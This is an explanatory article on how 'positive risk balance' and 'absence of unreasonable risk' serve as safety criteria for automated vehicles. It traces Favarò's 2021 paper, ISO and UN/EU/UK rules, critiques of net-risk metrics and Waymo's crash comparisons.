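# Francesca Favarò on "positive risk balance" and "absence of unreasonable risk" in automated driving

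## What do the two terms mean, and where do they come from?

"Positive risk balance" (PRB) and "absence of unreasonable risk" (AUR) are two criteria for deciding when a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. PRB holds when automated driving causes less harm than human driving. AUR holds when society would judge none of the remaining risk unacceptable in the context. Companies and regulators now have to decide whether driverless cars are safe enough in many cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, operates driverless taxis in about a dozen US cities, according to McDowell (2026), and the company reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026.

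In October 2021 Francesca Favarò, then a safety researcher at Waymo, published a short paper on how the two concepts relate. She found that people use "positive risk balance" in two different senses. She had already co-written *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which describes how the company judges whether its cars are ready for a given place. She later became Waymo's Head of Safety Best Practices, the title SAE's *The Urgency of AV Safety* (2024) gives her. She is also the first author of *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a Waymo paper on approving new versions of the driving system.

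### A taxi, a van and a pedestrian

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain.

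*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) adopts the ISO definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. For example, when a Level 4 taxi drives down a city street where a delivery van parked just before a crosswalk hides anyone about to step out, the risk depends on how often the taxi would fail to stop for a pedestrian and how fast it would be going when it hit one.

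To use invented figures, suppose that in every million miles the fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle, and that one in 10,000 of these meetings would end in an injury. That makes one injury every ten million miles. The engineers then program the car to slow down whenever something blocks its view, a measure Favarò and colleagues give as an example. The rate drops to one injury in a million meetings, or one every billion miles. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk.

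Whether it is low enough depends on a stated acceptance criterion, which, when met, represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. Here the company might choose a limit of one injury in 50,000 meetings. It cannot observe the true rate directly, so it also needs a validation target, the value it will use to argue that the car meets the criterion. The company can calculate this target with basic statistics. If each meeting carries an independent probability *p* of injury, the chance of *n* meetings in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls below 5 percent once *n* passes about 3/*p*. If *p* is one in 50,000, the target is 150,000 realistic meetings without an injury, on a test track or in a trustworthy simulation.

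The company would include this result in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The hidden pedestrian would be a small part of it, alongside evidence about failing brakes, sensor blind spots and people tampering with the car.

None of these definitions gives the figure of one in 50,000. The company could base it on the record of human drivers on similar streets, as in PRB, or on what people will tolerate, which is closer to AUR.

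### Positive risk balance

The phrase "positive risk balance" comes from Germany. In 2016 the federal transport ministry, the BMVI, convened a fourteen-member ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules and treats the licensing of automated driving as a "risk decision". Under rule 2, licensing is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission described as "a positive balance of risks".

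As worded, this condition is necessary for a licence but not sufficient, since a system that meets it may still fall short of other rules, such as rule 5, under which vehicles should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Rule 3 is somewhat more permissive, in that technologically unavoidable residual risks are no argument against introducing automated driving if the balance is "fundamentally positive". The commission left both sides of the balance rather open. "Human driving" could mean the average driver, a sober one or a good one, and the commission specified no unit for measuring harm.

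A summary printed in Traffic Technology Today described automated driving as ethically necessary if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. This differs from the commission's wording in two ways. It refers to accidents where the commission referred to harm, although a car could crash less often and still injure more people. It also turns a minimum condition for a licence into something close to a duty to automate, whereas the commission wrote only that introducing such systems "may be" mandated.

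Two years after the commission reported, eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, adopted the phrase in *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel et al., 2019), a white paper on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The paper made PRB its overall goal, credited it to the Ethics Commission, and set the benchmark as the average human driving within the same operational design domain as the system. The domain matters because fatal crash rates vary widely between roads. By the paper's figures, there is one fatal crash per 228 million kilometres in the United States and one per 661 million on the German Autobahn. An Autobahn system that only matched the US average would have almost three times as many fatal crashes per kilometre as the traffic around it.

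Wood and colleagues also thought that a slightly negative balance in rare scenarios might be acceptable if the balance over all situations stayed positive. The taxi could then do a little worse than a human when someone carrying a mattress steps out from behind the van, as long as it compensated elsewhere, for instance by never driving tired.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the calculation behind such a claim for an ADS. For each scenario in the operational design domain, the calculation multiplies the exposure *E* (how often the car meets the scenario), the probability *P* of a crash in it and the severity *C* of the consequences, then adds up the products.

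*R* = Σ *E* × *P* × *C*

On this approach, PRB holds if *R* is lower for the automated system than for the human drivers in the comparison. The result depends on which drivers those are and what *C* includes, and usage varies. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* compares injuries and deaths with those of a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, presumably a higher standard than the average car on the road. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), people typically state PRB as a lower fatality rate than that of otherwise comparable human-driven vehicles, though a fuller account would include injuries and perhaps property damage. It also mentions unimpaired drivers as another possible baseline. The same fleet could have a positive balance against one of these benchmarks and a negative balance against another.

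### Absence of unreasonable risk

AUR has older roots, in both law and engineering. US federal law has defined "motor vehicle safety" in terms of unreasonable risk since 1966. The definition, now at 49 U.S. Code 30102(a)(9), is the performance of a vehicle or its equipment in a way that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from the vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. It also covers safety when the vehicle is not in operation, and it does not use human drivers as a benchmark. Favarò and colleagues cite this provision when they call AUR a regulatory requirement in the United States as well as an aspiration.

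The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), enforces the law along the same lines. It acts when a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe the recall of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They observe that NHTSA has not historically considered whether a vehicle shows a positive risk balance overall.

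In engineering, AUR belongs to functional safety, the discipline of preventing harm when electrical and electronic parts malfunction. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Unreasonable risk is risk that people would judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means physical injury to people. The definition thus leaves society to decide which risks are acceptable, but doesn't specify who should decide on society's behalf or how.

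Under absence of unreasonable risk (AUR), safety is a matter of degree. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute notions of safety, on which any risk is too much, from relative notions, on which a sufficiently low risk is tolerable. AUR is a relative notion. Everyday usage tends towards the absolute, and the review quotes a dictionary that equates being safe with not being "in danger or at risk". A taxi built to that definition would have to slow to a crawl beside every parked van, and might not be able to pass at all. Nolte and colleagues warn that such overly cautious behaviour sacrifices mobility, which is the reason for having the vehicle.

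The automotive industry tends to apply ISO 26262 one hazard at a time, as Koopman and Widen describe. Engineers identify the malfunctions that could hurt someone and rate each by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and whether the people involved could still avert the harm. They then apply safety measures until no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. For the taxi, one such hazard would be a brake controller that fails just as the pedestrian steps out. The standard does not explicitly require engineers to add the hazards up into a net risk for the whole vehicle, but a PRB claim needs that total. By contrast, UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, concerns the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the risks.

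ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. The taxi's cameras cannot see through the van however well they work, and its software may fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. Engineers call these functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 keeps the definitions of safety and risk from ISO 26262, and the definitions of acceptance criterion and validation target used for the taxi come from its 2022 edition. A developer can use these two terms to turn AUR from a moral judgement into something to test. An acceptance criterion could be qualitative, such as "the car always slows when a parked vehicle blocks its view of a crosswalk", but the developer still has to specify a measurable target for it.

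A comparison with human drivers can serve as an acceptance criterion. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) discusses PRB as one such criterion, together with older rules from other industries such as ALARP (reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable) and GAMAB (a new system must be at least as good as the existing one). On this reading, PRB is one possible test for AUR, but the definitions leave open whether it is a sufficient one.

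### Both ideas in the same documents

Wood and colleagues use both the German idea and the ISO one. A few glossary entries after defining PRB, they define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards, and they define unreasonable risk in the words of ISO 26262. So PRB is their goal and AUR is their definition of safety, but they do not state how the two are linked. It is unclear whether a positive balance is enough to make a car safe, whether it is an extra demand on a car that is already safe, or which prevails when a car meets only one of the two. Their entry for "acceptable risk" does not help much. It refers to the remaining risk that the developing company argues is acceptable and that also meets legal and social acceptance criteria, and it does not mention human drivers.

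In December 2020 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems. Its chapter on "safety vision" closely follows the white paper's, with a section on background and a section on principles, but ISO (2020) adds a section between them headed "Positive risk balance and avoidance of unreasonable risk". Both terms appear again in the chapter on testing, where the first challenge ISO lists is to demonstrate both statistically without a driver's intervention. The benchmark for PRB is again human driving performance. Joining the terms with "and" suggests that they are separate requirements and that a developer must meet both.

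ISO withdrew the report in April 2025 and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083. The preparation of that specification also drew on both lines of thought. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, one objective was a safety case pattern based on the recommendations of the German Ethics Commission. The draft that Favarò and colleagues quote also called for explicit risk acceptance criteria "for each known source of harm", which is the hazard-by-hazard approach of functional safety.

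European type-approval rules define unreasonable risk by comparison with a human driver. Nolte and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems, and the European Union's 2022 regulation for Level 4 vehicles both use the term for an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

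## What did Favarò's 2021 paper conclude, and what have rule-makers done since?

When Favarò wrote her 2021 paper, the international discussion of what makes an ADS "safe enough" had come to focus on how PRB and AUR relate. She thought the participants first needed a shared understanding of the terms. The paper therefore starts with PRB and AUR, then summarises the positions in the debate, and concludes that PRB has two possible interpretations and that people who fail to distinguish them can misunderstand each other's positions. The value of this conceptual argument depends on whether the distinction clears up real disagreements.

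### The debate before the paper

A 2020 presentation for SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, reproduces requirements that a UN working group was then discussing. One was that an automated vehicle should pose no unreasonable safety risk to its driver or anyone else on the road. Another was that it should perform at least as safely as a human driver, "i.e. achieve a neutral or positive risk balance". This second requirement was in square brackets, which UN drafters put around wording they have not yet agreed on. The presenter asked "How to assess this?" beneath it, then moved on to an approach based on an "attentive human driver".

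Someone who thinks freedom from unreasonable risk is enough would delete the bracketed sentence, while someone who worries that a car could meet that requirement and still drive worse than a person would keep both. If unreasonable risk is defined by the human driving record, the two sentences mean the same thing. Later standards and regulations come close to each of these positions.

### Two interpretations of one phrase

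Two uses of "positive risk balance" (PRB) in the literature fit Favarò's description. One treats PRB as an outcome on the road. The 2019 white paper's definition, which Koopman and Widen summarise, does this by including fewer crashes on average than a human driver has. Checking whether PRB holds in this sense requires counting the harm over many miles of automated driving and comparing it with the human rate for the same kind of road.

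Crash statistics can show whether a car has achieved PRB only after a lot of driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* takes some reasonable definition of PRB as the goal and is about how to decide before deployment whether a car will achieve it. Fatal crashes show why this is difficult. The United States has somewhat under 40,000 a year over about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles, or roughly one per 140 million kilometres, which is more often than the white paper's figure implied. At that rate, the 3/*p* rule used for the taxi gives about 420 million kilometres. A fleet would have to drive that far without a fatal crash before its owner could claim, with 95 percent confidence, a lower rate than the average. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 435 million kilometres, only just exceed that distance, and a single fatal crash would increase the distance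 required. Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less driving, but it still requires a fleet on the road.

In the other use, PRB is an acceptance criterion that engineers apply during development. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* discusses it in this role. The engineers estimate how often human drivers cause harm in a given situation, set a limit at or below that rate, derive a validation target from the limit, and test the car against that target before launch.

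In the process described in *Risk Management Core* (2023), the developer assigns each identified risk to one or more acceptance criteria, weighs the different kinds of risk against one another, and compares the residual risk with the level that counts as unreasonable. The developer reduces the risk and repeats these steps until the car meets the criteria, then moves on to the safety argument. The paper warns that the comparison is not straightforward when the criterion is as general as a number of deaths per year or a positive balance of risks. An engineer cannot tell from a limit on yearly deaths, for example, how well the taxi has to handle a parked van.

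Suppose a transport ministry and a taxi company are negotiating a first permit. The ministry's official says PRB cannot be a condition because nobody can demonstrate it before launch. The company's engineer replies that the company demonstrates it before every release. Both are right, because they are referring to different evidence. The official means the fleet's record on public roads, which does not exist yet. The engineer means the limit of one injury in 50,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians, which the company took from the record of human drivers and tested in 150,000 simulated encounters. They could agree on a permit that requires the test now and a review of the crash record later.

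Favarò argued that the two interpretations can complement each other and that one can also consider them independently. In the taxi example, if many people in a city drive drunk or tired, the fleet could injure fewer people per mile than they do and still miss its limit for hidden pedestrians. It could also pass every simulated test and do worse than human drivers on the road, perhaps because the simulation left out the cars that run into the back of a taxi when it brakes hard. Neither result guarantees the other, but they are more useful together because the road record shows whether the tests predicted correctly.

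### What "non-prescriptive" means

Her last point was that both interpretations fit within non-prescriptive guidelines for ADS safety. A prescriptive rule specifies what the car must do. SIP-adus gives an example from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, for the case where another car cuts in ahead. Once that car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the automated car must avoid a collision if

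TTC > *u* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here TTC is the time to collision in seconds, or the gap divided by the closing speed, and *u* is the closing speed in metres per second. The 6 stands for braking at 6 metres per second squared. Braking that hard from a closing speed *u* takes *u*²/12 metres of gap, and dividing by *u* gives *u*/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds gives the car time to react. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, so the automated car must not hit the other one if the gap is larger than nearly 12 metres.

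A tester can check this rule in an afternoon, but it covers only one manoeuvre, and no regulator could write such a formula for everything that happens on a city street. Under a non-prescriptive guideline, each company would choose its own criteria and justify them with evidence. For example, one company could use the human record as a limit during development, while another could commit to a crash rate below that of human drivers.

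In her 2021 paper, Favarò found room for both interpretations of PRB and objected to people confusing them. She did not argue for AUR and against PRB, though the paper could easily be read that way, especially by someone who knows that she later wrote about AUR as Waymo's safety goal.

### The ISO specification

ISO/TS 5083, the 2025 successor to ISO's technical report, similarly treats AUR as the goal and a comparison with human drivers as one way of working towards it. It lists "quantitative risk balance", in the development sense of the phrase, among its example solutions for defining risk acceptance criteria. The example is optional, whereas the earlier report had seemed to require both PRB and AUR. While the specification was still in preparation, Favarò and colleagues described it as one of the efforts to formalise AUR through one or more acceptance criteria and their validation targets.

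The specification has limited force. The British Standards Institution's edition, *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, presents it as guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, trucks and buses. It exempts any system already in operation or under development when it was published, which would include the one Waymo was then running.

### The European Union

EU law uses language similar to AUR but defines unreasonable risk by comparison with manual driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions under which manufacturers can get approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. Article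 2 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations".

Nolte and colleagues attribute the phrase "competently and carefully driven" to both this regulation and UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rule for Level 3. The phrase does not appear in the 2022 text of the EU regulation, which uses a manually driven vehicle as its benchmark without specifying how well the person drives. The vehicles compared must be of the same kind, so a driverless minibus is compared with a minibus that has a driver, not with the average private car.

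By this definition, a minibus whose overall risk equals the human level poses no unreasonable risk. The German Ethics Commission had asked for a reduction in harm, so the EU is slightly more lenient on this point. The regulation uses the vocabulary of AUR, but a neutral or positive risk balance satisfies it.

The definition is hard to reconcile with others in the same article. The regulation defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risks when something malfunctions. A brake failure could at least be compared with one in a manual vehicle, but a failure of the laser sensor on the roof has no equivalent in manual driving. An "overall level of risk" is also a property of the whole vehicle, so an engineer needs another criterion to judge whether that one hazard is acceptable.

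The regulation is in force, and the Commission amended it in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and lifted earlier limits on how many vehicles a manufacturer could have approved. More vehicles will provide more data for the comparison.

### The United Nations

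The new UN rules, which come from the same line of drafting as the bracketed sentence of 2020, require both. In January 2026 the responsible UN working party agreed on a draft. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its central principle is that an ADS must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and report serious events once the vehicles are on the road.

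It isn't entirely clear how the two halves of the principle relate. The "and" suggests two separate requirements, but according to the same report, the regulation also treats the careful driver concept as key to minimising unreasonable risk. That would make the careful driver more a means to AUR than an extra condition.

The benchmark has also changed since 2020, to a competent and careful driver. A risk balance compares the ADS with actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, but the new benchmark is a standard of conduct, and nobody keeps crash statistics for drivers who meet it. In May 2026, the UK proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Another proposal listed there describes the driver as a "general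 concept and technology-neutral comparator", under which no single approach is presumed better than others.

That proposal distinguishes approaches based on a reference driver from those based on behaviour. For the taxi, the first might mean modelling a driver with a certain reaction time and checking whether that driver would have stopped for the pedestrian. The second might mean checking that the taxi slows down beside parked vans, as a careful person would. A manufacturer may combine the two approaches. It may also use data on real drivers, but it has to select and interpret the data suitably, because raw crash rates would include careless drivers.

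This is the non-prescriptive approach in practice, and it has critics. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is sound in general but insufficient without objective criteria for judging compliance. It also warned that without independent review, a safety case could become a paper exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The objection seems fair, because if two companies may define the careful driver differently, a regulator who cannot check their definitions has little to enforce. The public may also want more than equivalence with a human driver. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68 percent of US adults said that automated vehicles should meet stricter safety standards than ordinary cars.

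The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in charge, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. It voted twice because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

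The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object within six months. More than half of the members voted in June, all in favour, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

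The American vote does not by itself change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules, but it can decline by giving written notice of the reason. For now, the federal standard remains unreasonable risk, with no human benchmark.

### The United Kingdom

The UK gives priority to comparative safety. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Neither aim mentions unreasonable risk, but the Act does require self-driving vehicles to be acceptably safe, which is a related idea.

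The driver in the first aim is familiar from British criminal law, where careless driving means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to a single incident, such as a taxi that hits a pedestrian beside a van. The second aim is a positive risk balance in the outcome sense, for all traffic in the country. The government can forecast that balance before it authorises a vehicle, but it will need years of crash records to check the forecast.

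## If an automated vehicle is safer than human drivers, is its remaining risk reasonable?

The remaining risk may be unreasonable, because a fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still put some people at a risk that society would reject. A fleet can also be less safe than the drivers it replaces even if it has no identifiable unreasonable hazard. The engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen observe that people discussing robotaxis often presume that a positive risk balance yields an absence of unreasonable risk, and they doubt that it does.

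### Two totals and a set of limits

Some notation helps here, though it is only an illustration and not Favarò's own. Let *i* stand for one hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden by a van. For each hazard, *aᵢ* is the probability that the automated car causes harm over a given distance, *hᵢ* is the same probability for human drivers, and *sᵢ* is the severity of the harm. PRB compares two totals:

Σ *aᵢsᵢ* < Σ *hᵢsᵢ*

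AUR sets a limit *Lᵢ* on each hazard and a limit *L* on the whole:

*aᵢsᵢ* ≤ *Lᵢ* for every *i*, and Σ *aᵢsᵢ* ≤ *L*

A car can meet the PRB condition even if one term is very large, as long as the others are small enough to offset it. The table gives invented figures for serious injuries per 100 million miles in one city, with all serious injuries counted as equally severe.

| People injured (invented figures) | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
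|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 90 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Total injuries halve, so the fleet has a positive risk balance. But pedestrian injuries double. This is risk transfer, in which total harm falls but harm to one group rises. If society will not accept more danger to pedestrians than they face today, the limit for pedestrian injuries is 10 and the fleet does not achieve absence of unreasonable risk (AUR).

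One could try to fix the total by giving pedestrians more weight. If a pedestrian's injury counts *w* times as much as an occupant's, the two columns balance when 30 + 20*w* = 90 + 10*w*, so the balance turns negative only when *w* is greater than six. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, rejects weighting altogether, because any set of weights lets one group's safety concerns override another's. He would rather set a threshold for each concern and require a car to meet all of them.

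The fleet's defenders have a serious argument too, because banning it would lead to 50 more serious injuries every 100 million miles. But the city could ask the company to fix the problem instead. If slowing down near parked vehicles would bring pedestrian injuries back to 10 and add a minute to each trip, the extra injuries would be hard to call reasonable. If no such fix exists, the case for accepting them is stronger, although people who mostly walk would gain little.

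AUR also does not imply that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. The roads would probably become more dangerous, because most human drivers are older and safer, yet there might be no specific fault for a regulator to recall. The example is mainly an objection to how regulators apply AUR, one defect at a time, because a low enough limit on overall risk would rule out the fleet.

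The answer depends on how the limits are set. The European type-approval rules define unreasonable risk by the overall level alone, so *L* depends on which human driver is the benchmark. If the benchmark is the average driver, which the EU's 2022 regulation does not rule out, PRB implies AUR by definition and the fleet in the table passes. If it is the competent and careful driver of UN Regulation No. 157, *L* is below the average driver's 100, and the fleet could fail despite halving the total. If a regulator instead set every *Lᵢ* at the human figure for that hazard, the fleet would fail, but any car that passed would have at least a neutral risk balance.

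### Which human driver?

Whether a fleet meets PRB can also depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sober, attentive drivers cause 40 serious injuries per 100 million miles and do 90 percent of the driving. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause 640 per 100 million miles and do the rest. The average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 640 = 100, as in the table. The fleet's rate of 50 is half that average but 25 percent higher than the rate for sober, attentive drivers.

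The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether its roads will get safer has reason to use the average, because drunk drivers are part of the traffic that the taxis would join. Someone choosing between a taxi and driving home sober has more use for the other figure. For that person, the taxi in this example is riskier.

Waymo's published crash comparison uses all human drivers as its benchmark. Waymo says it does this to measure the effect on the status quo, and because nobody has reliable figures for how many miles people drive sober or impaired in a given city. When it tests collision avoidance during development, it uses a stricter benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict".

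### The case against relying on net risk

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept positive risk balance as necessary for safety but argue that it is far from enough. One reason they give is that a fair comparison is difficult. Driving a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather is very different from the driving of the average American, whose car is 12 years old and who also drives in snow and on dangerous secondary roads. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate varies by a factor of about five with the type of road alone.

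The cars being compared differ, as well as the roads. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which an automated fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than the traffic around it, but only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking. The computer might still be a worse driver than a person in the same car. This probably doesn't explain Waymo's results. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo reports that its injury insurance claims were 92 percent below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent below those for newer ones, from model years 2018 to 2021.

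On risk transfer, Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 recommendation by a European Commission expert group that no category of road user should face more harm, even if net harm falls. The affected group could be narrower than pedestrians, such as road workers, children or people who use wheelchairs, and a city's crash statistics may not identify them.

They also base an argument on negligence law. If a human driver runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, a court would normally find the driver negligent, whatever the driver's record. As they put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold a computer driver to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. This is a convincing reason to make companies answer for particular crashes, but less clearly a reason to keep a fleet off the road, since judging one crash in court is a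 different decision from granting a permit as a regulator.

The remaining problem is the number of miles. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to measure a fatality rate. Waymo has since driven far more, but the other half of the objection still applies. Every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so one bad software update or one large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once. The 3/*p* rule used for the taxi assumes that events are independent. If they aren't, a long run without a death is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

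It is also unclear how large an improvement people want. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based estimate that the public might tolerate a system four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require one about a hundred times as safe. Others have argued for deploying automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, because waiting longer would lead to more deaths.

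### A procedure for showing a positive balance

Researchers at BMW had by then worked out a procedure that deals with some of these objections. They borrowed its outline from European drug approval, where regulators also have to weigh benefits against harms using limited data. Their example is a Level 3 system for German motorways that drives at up to 130 kilometres per hour.

The engineers begin with the human record, expressed as the average distance *d* between crashes:

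*d* = *m* / *n*

Here *m* is the distance people drive in a year and *n* is the number of crashes. The researchers count every motorway crash that the system could affect, including those at speeds above 130 km/h, because a car that cannot go that fast prevents them. For fatal crashes, *d* ranged from 591 to 782 million kilometres in the years they examined, so two companies that started from different years could set quite different targets. The researchers therefore average *d* over several years, add two standard deviations, and recommend a further safety factor for uncertainty about sensors and simulations.

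They then divide this target among driving scenarios, so engineers know, for instance, how many crashes per hour of driving the system may have in lane changes. Before launch, they simulate the system and a model of a human driver in the same traffic, and weight the results by how often each kind of conflict occurs in national crash statistics. In the example, crashes fell by 31.8 percent. After launch, the cars log dangerous situations, which gives an early indication of whether the forecast was right.

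This lets others inspect the baseline and avoids waiting years for fatal crashes. The problem of risk transfer remains, as BMW's own example shows. In a few scenarios, including one with a jaywalking pedestrian, the system crashed about as often as the human model or slightly more, although the collisions with the pedestrian were less severe. The overall balance was still positive. The researchers use that balance in addition to standards such as ISO 26262, and they leave it to society to decide how much residual risk is acceptable.

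### Who decides what is reasonable?

AUR has its own weakness at that last step. In the table, the limit of 10 pedestrian injuries came from human drivers' record. The ISO definition doesn't specify a limit or who should choose one, so "valid societal moral concepts" could justify 5 or 15 just as well. UL 4600 is no stricter. Koopman and Widen note that it lets whoever writes each safety case define "safe."

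The law is often just as imprecise. Nolte and colleagues found that neither UN Regulation No. 157 nor the EU's 2022 regulation defines "risk" or "safety", although both explain when a risk is unreasonable. Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles has a more serious problem, because its requirements conflict. One paragraph forbids operation that endangers life and limb, a requirement no vehicle on a public road could fully satisfy. Another allows danger up to the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex requires test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A fleet exactly as safe as local drivers would meet only the second of these three requirements.

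Defenders of AUR reply that explicit, justified acceptance criteria fill the gap. Favarò and colleagues take this approach, and Waymo now uses twelve criteria. With explicit criteria, critics have something specific to dispute. A pedestrian group that thinks 10 injuries is too many can ask why the company didn't choose 5, whereas it could do little with a bare assurance that the risk is reasonable.

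This supplies the missing number, but a company can justify its criteria carefully and still be the only party that approved them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) discuss the same difficulty for AI systems generally in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. They defend reasonableness as a standard, provided the judgement is principled and transparent and the people affected have a say in it. For the taxi, pedestrians or their representatives would help set the limit before the company tests against it.

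### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Reduction against human benchmark | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
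| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The reduction in serious crashes implies that Waymo's vehicles had about 3, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the upper 95 percent confidence limit for a count of 3 is about 9. Pedestrian injuries fell by more than injuries overall, so the figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians as a group. Koopman and Widen also worry that a fleet could constantly be hit from behind and blame the other drivers. Waymo's count addresses this concern because it includes crashes regardless of fault. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48 percent, a smaller reduction than for most other crash types.

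Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from operators, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It limits the police records to passenger vehicles on similar roads and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent with it.

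More importantly, the comparison excludes freeways, does not adjust for time of day, and combines many versions of the software. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Results can also be less favorable under a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but more than for human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). By Waymo's own count, which runs to June 2026, injury crashes in Austin were 84 percent below the benchmark.

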